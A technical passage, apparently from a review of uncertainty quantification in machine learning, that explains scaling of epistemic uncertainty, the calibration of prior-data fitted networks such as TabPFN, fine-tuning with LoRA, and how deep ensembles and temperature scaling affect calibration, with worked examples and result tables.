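In a linear model with a fixed number of weights, epistemic variance eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training cases. No comparable theorem covers overparameterised networks. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured the decline instead. For each test case they computed

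epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions,

which is zero when all the sampled networks agree. On image benchmarks, this quantity roughly followed a power law, N^γ, for dropout, ensembles and partly Bayesian networks sampled by Monte Carlo. With γ = −1, halving the uncertainty takes twice as many cases. With γ = −0.5 it takes four times as many, and with γ = −0.2 it takes 32 times as many.

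The exponent γ changed with the architecture, the dropout rate and the optimiser, and Rosso and colleagues have no theory that predicts it. Combining dropout with an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss made the estimated uncertainty rise with more data. Someone planning a study would therefore have to estimate γ from subsets of their own data, using the same training procedure throughout.

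The simplest test was a two-dimensional classification problem, with a small network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A line fitted to results from up to a few thousand cases correctly predicted the uncertainty at a million. Another test used linearised Laplace on samples of 5 to 500 cases, with priors of widely differing strength. The uncertainty curves differed at first but all approached the 1/N rate as the sample grew, so the prior mattered most in the smallest samples.

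In Phi-2, a fine-tuned language model, the estimated uncertainty stayed flat however many examples were used. The estimate came from a Laplace approximation applied to the small set of weights added for fine-tuning. One proposed explanation is the vast amount of text in the model's original training.

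## Can a prior learned from other datasets make up for missing data?

A learned prior can only partly make up for missing data. Networks pretrained on millions of artificial datasets often predict well from a few hundred real cases, and their probabilities tend to need less correction than those of other classifiers. But their calibration is limited by how realistic their prior is. In a simulation with known risks, the newest version of TabPFN, the best-known network of this kind, was about as well calibrated as a penalised logistic regression. Both methods often produced noticeably miscalibrated risks, even when trained on samples of 3,000 patients.

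### Training on invented datasets

A Bayesian neural network needs a new approximation of its posterior for every dataset. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) moves nearly all of that work to a single training phase. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that PFNs approximated Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks orders of magnitude faster than standard samplers. Pretraining repeats four steps:

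1. Draw a data-generating rule from the prior, such as a coin's share of heads or a small network with random weights.
2. Generate a dataset from that rule.
3. Hide the outcomes of some of the cases.
4. Give the network the remaining cases and the features of the hidden ones, and adjust its weights to raise the probability it assigns to the hidden outcomes.

The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which can take a whole table as its input.

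The coin shows what this training achieves. Suppose the simulator draws a million coins from the flat prior and tosses each four times, hiding the last toss. About 250,000 coins start with three heads, and 200,000 of those land heads again. Whenever the network sees three heads, its average loss for predicting heads with probability q is therefore

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.8. This is the posterior predictive probability under the flat prior, although nobody has calculated a posterior. Predicting 0.95 would raise the loss from 0.50 to 0.64.

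The same argument holds for any prior that a computer can simulate. Shi, Liu and Guo (2026), in *TabCUQ*, write the average loss as

constant + average of KL(posterior predictive distribution ‖ network's prediction).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a network that minimised this loss perfectly would output the posterior predictive distribution for every dataset the prior can generate.

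It also explains why a network with millions of weights need not overfit 50 new cases. The network takes the cases as inputs and doesn't change its weights. For the coin, an ideal network would compute (s + 1)/(N + 2) from s heads in N tosses, and this rule is fixed however many weights represent it. The weights could still overfit the artificial datasets, but the simulator can keep producing new datasets. Noise in the 50 cases still affects the predictions, just as getting three heads in three tosses by chance moves the coin's forecast to 0.8.

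### How close the network comes to the posterior

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of error. First, a small dataset leaves even an exact Bayesian analysis uncertain. Second, the network may fail to reproduce that analysis, which is the only one of the three errors that more pretraining can reduce. Third, real data may not resemble the prior.

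To measure how closely the PFN approximates the true posterior, researchers generated realistic tables of features and labelled them with random networks of two hidden layers with 16 units each. This prior is simple enough that they could sample the posterior directly, using 24 chains per dataset. The PFN's negative log-likelihood (NLL) was only slightly worse than the sampler's. The gap was largest for table sizes that were rare in pretraining. When pretraining drew all sizes equally often, the gap was larger for small tables than for large ones, so a network built mainly for large tables may be a poorer approximation on small ones.

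Separately pretrained copies of a PFN also gave different predictions, even with larger networks or more artificial data. Averaging several copies consistently improved predictions on 30 real classification datasets, but these tests used 1,000 or 10,000 training cases.

### From TabPFN to TabPFN-3

The first TabPFN (2022) handled only small tables of clean numerical data. The second, published in 2025, added support for categories, missing values and outliers. The table below lists the largest datasets on which each version performed best in benchmarks. It is based on *TabPFN-3* (May 2026), a report by the developer, Prior Labs.

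| Version | Rows | Features | Weights, classification | Weights, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million | – |
| TabPFN v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million | 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million | 10 million |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million | 13 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million | 58 million |

TabPFN-3 can also take 20,000 features if there are only 1,000 rows.

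The prior is a computer program. For each artificial dataset, it draws a random causal graph, computes every variable from its parents in the graph plus noise, and picks some variables as features and one as the outcome. Prior Labs changes the program between versions. For example, TabPFN-2.5 fitted rapidly oscillating functions poorly, so the prior for TabPFN-3 generates more of them. It also generates more spatial and temporal patterns, and tasks that require extrapolation. TabPFN-3's assumptions about real data therefore come from its developers' choices about what to simulate.

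The architecture adds assumptions of its own. TabPFN-3 computes the probability of a class as a weighted average of the training labels,

P(class c) = Σ αᵢ × (1 if training case i belongs to class c, otherwise 0),

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and depend on the features. After three heads and no tails, this formula gives heads a probability of almost 1 whatever the weights are, while the exact answer under the flat prior is 0.8. Most real training sets contain every class, so the limit matters mainly when an outcome is very rare.

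The TabPFN-3 report's evidence on very small samples comes from six classification datasets, mostly from biomedicine, with 102 to 322 cases and 1,117 to 22,215 features. TabPFN-3 had the best AUROC when it averaged 32 runs on different subsets of the features, but AUROC does not measure calibration. For regression, Prior Labs calls the predictive distributions well calibrated because they had the best pinball loss, but this score for predicted quantiles also improves when predictions are more accurate. The test covered only quantiles from 10% to 90%, so it does not show whether 95% intervals have the right coverage.

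### TabPFN against Gaussian processes

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, test such intervals directly. They compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes, which put a prior on functions through a kernel, using 10 or 40 training cases per input. The Gaussian processes had default settings from a software package that the group itself develops. Relative error is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes, so always predicting the mean scores about 1. The score for a 95% interval is

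width + 40 × distance by which the true value falls outside,

again divided by the standard deviation. Lower is better, and an interval that contains the true value has no penalty.

The table gives medians over 20 training sets. Buckling, Griewank and Rosenbrock are known functions with added noise (0.5% of the outcome's standard deviation). Elevators and Pumadyn are regression benchmarks that the group classes as real-world data. The numbers in brackets are the width and penalty that make up the interval score.

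| Problem (inputs) | Cases | Relative error, Gaussian process | Relative error, TabPFN | Interval score, Gaussian process | Interval score, TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling (4) | 40 | 0.174 | 0.419 | 1.567 (0.044 + 1.523) | 0.656 (0.655 + 0.001) |
| Buckling (4) | 160 | 0.016 | 0.097 | 0.056 (0.025 + 0.031) | 0.155 (0.153 + 0.002) |
| Griewank (10) | 100 | 0.011 | 0.512 | 0.111 (0.111 + 0.000) | 2.460 (2.270 + 0.190) |
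| Griewank (10) | 400 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.033 (0.028 + 0.005) | 0.469 (0.444 + 0.024) |
| Rosenbrock (10) | 100 | 0.459 | 0.379 | 2.206 (1.622 + 0.584) | 2.084 (2.015 + 0.069) |
| Rosenbrock (10) | 400 | 0.337 | 0.105 | 1.588 (1.194 + 0.394) | 0.500 (0.467 + 0.033) |
| Elevators (18) | 180 | 0.381 | 0.336 | 2.060 (1.292 + 0.768) | 1.591 (1.274 + 0.317) |
| Pumadyn (32) | 320 | 0.206 | 0.257 | 0.971 (0.762 + 0.209) | 1.202 (0.952 + 0.250) |

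If errors are normal and the intervals have the right width, the penalty should average about 19% of the width. On the buckling problem with 40 cases, the Gaussian process was more accurate than TabPFN, but its penalty was 35 times the width, so its intervals were far too narrow. The Gaussian process used one best estimate of each kernel setting, and 40 cases do not determine those settings well. Johnson and colleagues also found the likelihood hard to optimise on this problem because it was so flat. TabPFN made larger errors, but its intervals almost always contained the true value, which means they were too wide. With 160 cases, the Gaussian process did better on both measures.

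The Gaussian process easily outperformed TabPFN at both sample sizes on Griewank, whose smooth shape suits the default kernel. TabPFN was far less accurate with 100 cases, though its wide intervals reflected this. On Rosenbrock, which the default kernel suits poorly, TabPFN did better, by a wide margin with 400 cases. Switching kernels then improved the Gaussian process substantially, whereas changing TabPFN's settings did not meaningfully help on any of the problems. Someone who understands the function can use that knowledge to improve a Gaussian process, but the prior in TabPFN's weights is fixed.

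TabPFN's penalty was below 10% of the interval width in all six rows for known functions, which were nearly noise-free, so its intervals there were too wide. On the two real-world benchmarks the penalty was about 25% of the width, so either the intervals were slightly too narrow or the errors were too heavy-tailed.

### Five or twenty examples per class

TabPFN can also classify images, text and sound if another pretrained network, called an encoder, first turns them into a table of numbers. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, compared TabPFN-2.5 with eight other classifiers on the outputs of 11 encoders. They ran 22,820 tests on 14 datasets, with 2, 5 or 10 classes and 5 to 1,000 training examples per class. Averaged over all tests, TabPFN ranked first on NLL and expected calibration error (ECE), while logistic regression was marginally more accurate.

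TabPFN was weaker on the smallest samples than these averages show. With five examples per class, its accuracy was 74.2%, below logistic regression (78.7%) and three other classifiers. It still had the lowest NLL, but it had the lowest ECE only with 20 or more examples per class.

With 200 examples, 20 in each of ten classes, TabPFN had an accuracy of 86.0%, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.032 and a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.422. A small neural network trained on the encoders' full output had an accuracy of 85.0%, an ECE of 0.055 and an NLL of 0.531. TabPFN's predicted probabilities were better than the network's by a wider margin than its classifications were.

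Temperature scaling, which adds one parameter, removes much of that advantage when there are enough data. With 100 examples in each of ten classes, it cut logistic regression's ECE from 0.065 to 0.020, below uncorrected TabPFN's 0.027. Logistic regression's NLL fell from 0.537 to 0.319, still worse than TabPFN's 0.261, partly because TabPFN classified more cases correctly. Zhang and colleagues fitted these temperatures by cross-validation on the 1,000 training cases. They did not repeat the comparison with 5 or 20 examples per class, where a temperature is much harder to estimate.

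### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

The more common way to reuse a pretrained network is fine-tuning, which means training it further on the new cases. The starting weights act like the centre of a prior. In the system with three weights and two observations, starting from (1, 1, −1) instead of zero changed the prediction for (1, 1, 0) from 1 to 3. A Gaussian prior centred on those starting weights also gives 3. With τ = 1, the prediction's standard deviation is still 1.15, so pretraining changes the prediction but doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

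Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how far fine-tuning can go. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction,

W + BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. A matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 weights, but its correction with r = 8 has 12,288. That is still far more than 50 training cases.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned encoders for ten-class tasks. The table shows the encoders' accuracy on spoken digits, which differ greatly from the general sounds used in pre-training.

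| Method | 5 per class | 20 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, encoder frozen | 21.0% | 53.9% |
| TabPFN, encoder frozen | 42.3% | 76.4% |
| LoRA | 28.5% | 92.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 19.4% | 89.8% |

With 50 cases in total, using TabPFN as the classifier without fine-tuning the encoder worked best. With 200, both kinds of fine-tuning did much better than that, and replacing the LoRA network's linear classifier with TabPFN raised its accuracy further, to 94.8%.

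Fine-tuned networks had an average expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.13 and 0.23, depending on the sample size. Putting TabPFN on top of the fine-tuned encoder lowered this to 0.07 with 5 or 20 examples per class. The comparison slightly favours TabPFN because it used all the labelled cases, while fine-tuning held out a fifth of them to determine when to stop training. When both methods had the same data and a fitted temperature, their ECEs were similar.

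Fine-tuning can leave a network underconfident as well as overconfident. After full fine-tuning on 50 spoken digits per class, the network was right 98% of the time but never more than 25% confident, which gave an ECE of 0.80. Training had stopped when accuracy levelled off, before the logits had grown much. A single temperature fitted on the 100 held-out cases reduced the ECE to 0.016. By contrast, earlier studies cited by Zhang and colleagues found that language models' confidence kept rising during fine-tuning whether or not their answers were correct. The number of training steps can determine the confidence, as in the two-point logistic model.

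A Bayesian version of LoRA puts a distribution over A and B instead of over the whole network. A Laplace approximation for the correction above needs a covariance matrix with 151 million entries, compared with 348 billion for W. However, A and B affect the predictions only through their product, so the approximation is again applied to a curved set of good weights, as it was for the network uvx. An ensemble version trains several corrections from different random starts. B normally starts at zero, so every member begins with the pretrained network's predictions.

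Neither version accounts for uncertainty in the frozen weights. If the encoder confuses two spoken digits, every correction uses the same faulty features, so they may all be wrong at once. Corrections of this kind also produced the flat uncertainty estimates that Rosso and colleagues found for Phi-2.

### Calibrated by construction?

The training objective makes an ideal PFN calibrated on artificial datasets drawn from its prior. Among all such cases to which it assigns 80%, the event occurs in 80%. But this guarantee is an average over datasets from the prior, and it disappears if real datasets come from a different distribution. Suppose real coins are mostly close to fair and follow the Beta(10, 10) distribution. After three heads, the next toss lands heads 57% of the time, but a PFN trained on the flat prior still predicts 80%. More pretraining on that prior would only bring it closer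 to the wrong answer. The prior matters most when data are few, so the guarantee is weakest for the small datasets that make PFNs attractive.

In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) measured such errors directly by simulating patients with known risks, and fixed the rules for judging the results in advance. The study compared TabPFN-3.5 and two other pretrained models, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a version of Firth's logistic regression that matches the average predicted risk to the observed event rate. The 48 main scenarios had 200 to 3,000 training patients and event rates of 3%, 10% or 30%.

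TabPFN-3.5's average calibration error was equivalent to the regression's in 44 scenarios and lower in the other four, which all had 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. The criterion for equivalence was loose, since even the true risks counted as only equivalent to the regression in 12 of the 48 scenarios. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, the regression's median calibration slopes were 0.72 to 0.75, so its predictions were clearly too extreme. TabPFN-3.5's median slopes with 200 or 500 patients were 1.02 to 1.19, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too moderate.

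A method with a good median result can still do badly on the one dataset someone has. Ebrahim also counted how often a training sample gave an average risk within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at the 3% event rate), an intercept within 0.1 of zero and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The table shows the share of samples of 3,000 patients that met all three conditions, as a range over four shapes of the true risk function.

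| Event rate | Firth regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

TabICLv2 did so badly partly because its developers divide every logit by 0.9, which makes the probabilities more extreme. This step is not part of the Bayesian argument. In tests with 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, removing it eliminated about half of the model's calibration error. At a 3% event rate, the model's average predicted risk was only about 2.4%.

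The results were more favourable to pretrained models in 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, where their calibration error was meaningfully lower than the regression's in 25% to 38% of cases and never meaningfully higher. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results on 14 loan-default and 7 loan-loss datasets, with the largest gains in small or very unbalanced samples. However, TabICLv2 shows that a model can predict better than other methods without being calibrated.

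On four real clinical datasets, no model in Ebrahim's study stayed well calibrated when the event rate changed between populations. Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients largely corrected this. Refitting on only 100 could make calibration worse. In a simulated population with a 10% event rate, it raised the calibration error of TabPFN-3.5, trained on 500 patients, from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

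### Uncertainty about the average

A PFN's output also omits part of the epistemic uncertainty in a full posterior, just as the coin's forecast was 0.80 whether it had been tossed 3 times or 300.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) recovers this information by simulating future data. For the coin, this would mean drawing the next toss from the current forecast, updating the forecast, and continuing until the share of heads settles. Over many such runs, the final shares have the same spread as the exact posterior. For real tables, the paper uses an approximation that evaluates the PFN on the training data only once. But errors in the forecasts carry over into the simulated data. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that the coverage of such intervals can fall arbitrarily close to zero when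 the forecasting model misses relevant features of the data.

Shi and colleagues instead ask how the prediction would change with a different training sample of the same size. In one test, the outcome was sin(πx) plus noise and each sample had 300 cases. At x = −1.737 the true average outcome is 0.74, but TabPFN-2.6's predictions varied across 100 samples around an average of 0.57. In a study of protein stability with 100 cases per sample, the predicted effect of a mutation was positive in 6 of 20 samples and negative in the other 14.

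Their method, TabCUQ, builds an interval for the average outcome at a chosen input:

1. Predict each training case with a model that sees only the other four of five folds, and record the error.
2. Subtract the mean error from all the errors, flip the sign of each one at random, and add it back to that case's prediction to create a new outcome.
3. Run the pretrained model on the table with the new outcomes, and record its prediction at the chosen input.
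4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times. Let s be the standard deviation of the recorded predictions and r the largest distance between any of them and the original prediction.
5. Report the original prediction ± (1.96s + r).

The term 1.96s allows for variation between samples, and r roughly allows for bias. In eight simulations with one input and 300 cases, adding r raised the intervals' coverage of the true average near the edges of the data from 68–95% to 97–100%. On seven real datasets with 1,000 training cases, coverage rose from 61–84% to 97–100%. The true averages for these datasets are unknown, so coverage was measured against models trained on much larger samples. The intervals were about twice as wide as ones built with knowledge of the actual bias.

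The low coverage without r is compatible with the claim that PFNs are calibrated. Those intervals are not part of TabPFN's output, and even an exact posterior is biased for particular functions. For a coin with ν = 0.95, the estimate under a flat prior averages only 0.77 after three tosses. A Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average over the prior, but Shi and colleagues want the right coverage for each fixed function, which is closer to what someone needs when deciding whether one drug works.

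TabCUQ only partly achieves this. Its proof covers kernel regression, which predicts using a weighted average of nearby outcomes, but not pretrained networks. The allowance r also depends on the number of repetitions and is 9% to 14% larger with 500 than with 100. In a simulated treatment study with 600 patients, coverage at the point where treated patients were scarcest rose from 54% to only 89%.

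## What does averaging several networks change?

Averaging networks that differ only in their random seeds removes much of the error due to the seed, but none of the error due to an unrepresentative training sample. With a few hundred cases, the sample can matter far more than the seed. Averaging also makes predicted probabilities less extreme, which helps when the networks are overconfident but hurts when they are already calibrated or underconfident. In a study with 1,000 labelled images, averaging 30 networks more than doubled their calibration error on noisy test images, and rescaling with a single temperature then removed most of that error.

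### The variance of an average

Suppose that M networks each predict a patient's risk, that each prediction has variance σ², and that any two predictions have correlation ρ. Adding up the M variances and M(M − 1) covariances gives the variance of the average:

[Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²]/M² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

Adding networks shrinks only the term that contains M. With ρ = 0.6, five networks reduce the variance to 0.68σ² and thirty reduce it to 0.61σ², but no number of networks can bring it below 0.6σ². If the predictions were independent, five networks would reduce it to 0.2σ².

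When the networks share their training data and differ only in the seed, ρσ² is the variance due to the training sample and (1 − ρ)σ² is the variance due to the seed. Both can be roughly estimated from Miller and Blume's simulated patients. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, their large network's predictions spanned 49.1 percentage points across new samples of 500 cases and 13.7 points when only the seed changed. If these widths are proportional to standard deviations, and each new sample came with a new seed, the seed accounts for (13.7/49.1)², or 8%, of the variance, so ρ is about 0.92. Averaging five networks would then narrow the range only from 49.1 points to about 47.5. With 5,000 cases, the seed accounts for about 36% of the variance, and averaging five networks would narrow the range from 15.4 points to 13.0.

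Differences between the networks' predictions also come only from the random seed. With 500 cases, a 90% interval based on those differences would be less than a third as wide as it should be, and would contain the long-run average prediction only about 35% of the time.

For squared error, there is an exact rule for how much averaging helps on any one case:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the networks − variance of their predictions.

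If the true value is 10 and three networks predict 9, 12 and 15, their average prediction of 12 has a squared error of 4. The networks' own squared errors average 10, and the difference of 6 is the variance of their predictions. Because variance is never negative, the average prediction's squared error cannot exceed the networks' average squared error, although here it is higher than that of the best network, which predicted 9. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) point out that averaging cannot raise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) above the networks' own average either. Averaging can, however, raise calibration error above the networks' average.

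### How to train a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble is an average of networks that have the same architecture but train separately. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed it as a simple way to estimate uncertainty, use these steps:

1. Draw different random starting weights for each network. Five networks are the usual number.
2. Train each one on the whole training set, in its own random order, to minimise the NLL or another proper score.
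3. Average the predicted probabilities.

For a quantity such as blood pressure, each network outputs a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble predicts the average of the means, with variance

average noise variance + variance of the means.

The noise variance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means represents epistemic uncertainty. If the three networks above each estimate a noise variance of 4, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 4 + 6 = 10. A common shortcut is to train the networks on squared error alone and measure uncertainty only by their disagreement. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this clearly inferior to learning the noise variance.

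The networks differ because many settings of the weights fit the data, and training from different starting weights leads to different settings. Random ordering of the cases adds a little more variety. Training each network on a resampled dataset would add more, but it made the results worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments. Resampling 200 cases with replacement leaves only about 127 distinct ones, and the missing data tends to hurt the networks more than the variety helps.

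Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, with over a million training images, the test NLL was 0.959 for one network, 0.867 for two, 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten. These figures closely follow 0.77 + 0.19/M, where M is the number of networks, which has the same form as the variance formula. Five networks therefore gave about four fifths of the possible gain.

### An ensemble of three-weight models

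The system with three weights and two observations shows what disagreement between ensemble members can measure. The weights that fit both observations exactly are (0, 1, 1) + t(1, 1, −1), where t can be any number. Gradient descent never changes the component of the starting weights along (1, 1, −1), so the starting weights determine t. For example, a start at (0.6, −0.9, 0.3) has a component of (0.6 − 0.9 − 0.3)/3 = −0.2. Training ends at t = −0.2, where the prediction for the input (1, 1, 0) is 1 + 2t = 0.6.

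If we draw each member's starting weights independently from the prior, with standard deviation τ, then t is normal with mean 0 and variance 3τ²/9 = τ²/3, which is exactly the noise-free posterior derived earlier. With τ = 1, the members' predictions for (1, 1, 0) have the same standard deviation as before, 1.15. The members agree wherever the data determine the prediction. Ordinary training turns each draw from the prior into a draw from the posterior, so nobody has to calculate the posterior.

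If every member starts at zero, they all end at (0, 1, 1) and make identical predictions, even where the data provide no information. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the disagreement is 0.115. The starting scale therefore acts as the prior's scale, even though programmers usually choose it to make training run smoothly.

Five members also give only a rough estimate of the spread. When the true standard deviation is 1.15, the estimate from five draws falls between 0.40 and 1.93 in 95% of ensembles.

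When the targets are noisy, the ensemble members must be trained differently. For example, if a weight w has a prior variance of 1 and we observe a single y at x = 1 with a noise variance of 1, the posterior for w has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. The table compares four ways to train the members.

| Training of each member | Mean of w | Variance of w |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit from a random start | y | 0 |
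| Penalty on distance from zero (weight decay) | y/2 | 0 |
| Penalty on distance from the member's random start | y/2 | 1/4 |
| The same penalty, with fresh noise added to y for each member | y/2 | 1/2 |

Only the last method reproduces the posterior. It does so for any linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, and *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) calls it "sample-then-optimise". Under ordinary weight decay, all members of a linear ensemble reach the same best fit and so make the same predictions. Members of a neural network ensemble still differ under weight decay because networks have many separate good fits.

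### Where the match with the posterior breaks down

Very wide networks behave almost like linear models, so one might expect their ensembles to match a posterior too. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why they do not. For squared error and noise-free targets, a wide network with starting function f₀ ends training at

f(x*) = f₀(x*) + k*ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

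where f₀(X) contains the starting outputs for the training inputs. The kernel in k* and K measures how similarly two outputs respond to changes in all the weights. This would be a posterior draw if f₀ were a random function with that same kernel. But the random starting function has a smaller variance, which matches only the contribution of the last layer's weights. Training moves the hidden weights too, and their contribution to the prior variance is missing.

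The three-weight system has the same problem if the third weight always starts at zero but still changes in training. The variance of t falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the disagreement at (1, 1, 0) falls from 1.15 to 0.94. Adding a fixed random multiple of x₃ to each member's output restores the missing variance. For networks, He and colleagues do the equivalent by adding a random, untrainable function to each one. They prove that, in the limit of infinite width, the resulting ensemble samples a Gaussian process posterior and makes more conservative predictions than a standard ensemble.

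Osband and colleagues used a similar idea in randomised prior functions, which they introduced for reinforcement learning. Each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. Training adjusts only the trainable network, with a penalty that pulls its weights towards zero and noise added to the targets. In a linear model, this is the same as penalising the distance from a random start, so the members are exact posterior samples. Networks of ordinary width learn new features during training, so their members are only approximate posterior samples.

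Repulsive ensembles instead add a term to the training updates that pushes the members apart. In the three-weight system, members that all start at exactly zero would still receive identical updates and stay together, but if their starting weights differ even slightly, the term would drive them apart along (1, 1, −1), a direction in which the training error does not change. A prior is still necessary to determine how far the members should spread. More disagreement is not always better. Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe cases of "learner collusion", in which jointly trained members become more diverse without predicting new cases any better.

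When a linear classifier can separate the training classes, gradient descent approaches the same widest-margin separator from any start, so the starting point matters less as training continues. In the earlier example with two training cases and one weight, all the members become overconfident, and averaging them does not correct this.

### Averaging lowers confidence

The average of several probability distributions is usually less extreme than the distributions themselves. If three networks assign a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7. The entropy of the average distribution is at least as large as the average entropy of the individual distributions.

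Whether averaging helps depends on how well calibrated the individual networks are. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, and that two networks each rely on a different test. Each test is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each network gives a risk of 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, so both are perfectly calibrated. When both tests are positive, the average is 0.8, but the true risk is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. When the tests disagree, the average and the true risk are both 0.5. The average is too close to 0.5 for the 68% of patients whose tests agree.

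Doubling each network's logits makes it predict risks of 0.94 and 0.06, though it is still right only 80% of the time. Both networks are then overconfident, but their average matches the true risk for every patient.

| Risks given by each network | ECE, one network | ECE, average | NLL, one network | NLL, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.94 and 0.06 | 14% | 0% | 0.62 | 0.37 |

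The negative log-likelihood (NLL) improves either way because the average uses both tests. For the calibrated networks, applying a temperature of 0.5 to the average raises a predicted probability of 0.80 to 0.94, which brings the expected calibration error (ECE) back to zero and the NLL down to 0.37. Networks trained on the same data make more similar errors than these two, so averaging reduces their confidence less, and it doesn't reduce confidence at all when the networks are identical.

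### Thirty networks and 1,000 images

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found the same pattern in real networks trained on little data. They took 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, used 50 of them to fit a temperature, and trained ensembles of 30 networks. The table gives results for test images with added random noise.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
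| Single networks, on average | 59.4% | 6.6% | 1.24 |
| Average of the networks | 64.6% | 15.1% | 1.15 |
| Average, then temperature scaling | 64.6% | 1.7% | 1.06 |

Averaging improved the accuracy and the NLL but made the calibration much worse. Applying a single temperature to the averaged probabilities removed most of the calibration error and kept the higher accuracy. Fifty cases were enough to fit the temperature because it is only one parameter. By the earlier estimate of 1/(2n), fitting it adds about 0.01 to the expected NLL, far less than the gain of 0.09. Vector and matrix scaling, which have more parameters, overfitted the validation images.

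The networks were underconfident even before averaging because they were trained with mixup, a widely used way to enlarge small image datasets. Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same random proportions, so a network might be trained on a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog and learn to assign those probabilities. At the strength used here, the larger share averages 75%. Test images are not blended, so a network trained this way tends to be right more often than its confidence suggests. Averaging lowers the confidence further. Mixup was still useful, since ensembles with both mixup and a fitted temperature predicted better than ensembles with the temperature alone.

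Mixup is not necessary for the effect. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks without it on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-100.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the separately scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
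| Average of the unscaled networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

Averaging helped the overconfident networks and harmed the calibrated ones, as in the example with two tests. Temperature scaling should therefore come after averaging. Choosing one temperature for all the members, so that their average best fit the validation data, worked about equally well. It left each member slightly overconfident, which the averaging corrected.

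Rahaman and Thiery repeated their comparison with 50 different validation sets but kept the same training images, so the results do not show how much they would change with another small training set. A single temperature also cannot correct overconfidence equally well for every kind of image, because the networks were more overconfident on test images that were less similar to the training images, with or without mixup.

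### Tuning the ensemble instead of its members

The best settings for one network may not be the best for an ensemble, because averaging cancels some of the errors that regularisation would otherwise have to prevent. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared tuning for the average member with tuning for the whole ensemble on four classification tasks. On their smallest dataset, which had 3,288 molecular graphs for training and validation, they trained ensembles of four networks with 24,204 weights each.

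Tuning weight decay for the ensemble led to slightly weaker regularisation on three of the four tasks. On the molecular graphs, it lowered the error from 19.2% to 18.5% and the NLL from 0.443 to 0.435, with no change in ECE. Tuning reduced the ECE from 0.9% to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 0.1% to 0.4% on a large table of forest data.

Early stopping gave more consistent gains. Stopping training when the whole ensemble's validation NLL was best, instead of stopping each member at its own best point, lowered the ensemble's error and NLL on every task. The members trained for longer and were usually less well calibrated individually, but averaging more than made up for this. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit. Without this kind of early stopping, a shared temperature improved calibration on three tasks but could worsen it on the molecular graphs, so the large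 improvement that Rahaman and Thiery found is not guaranteed.

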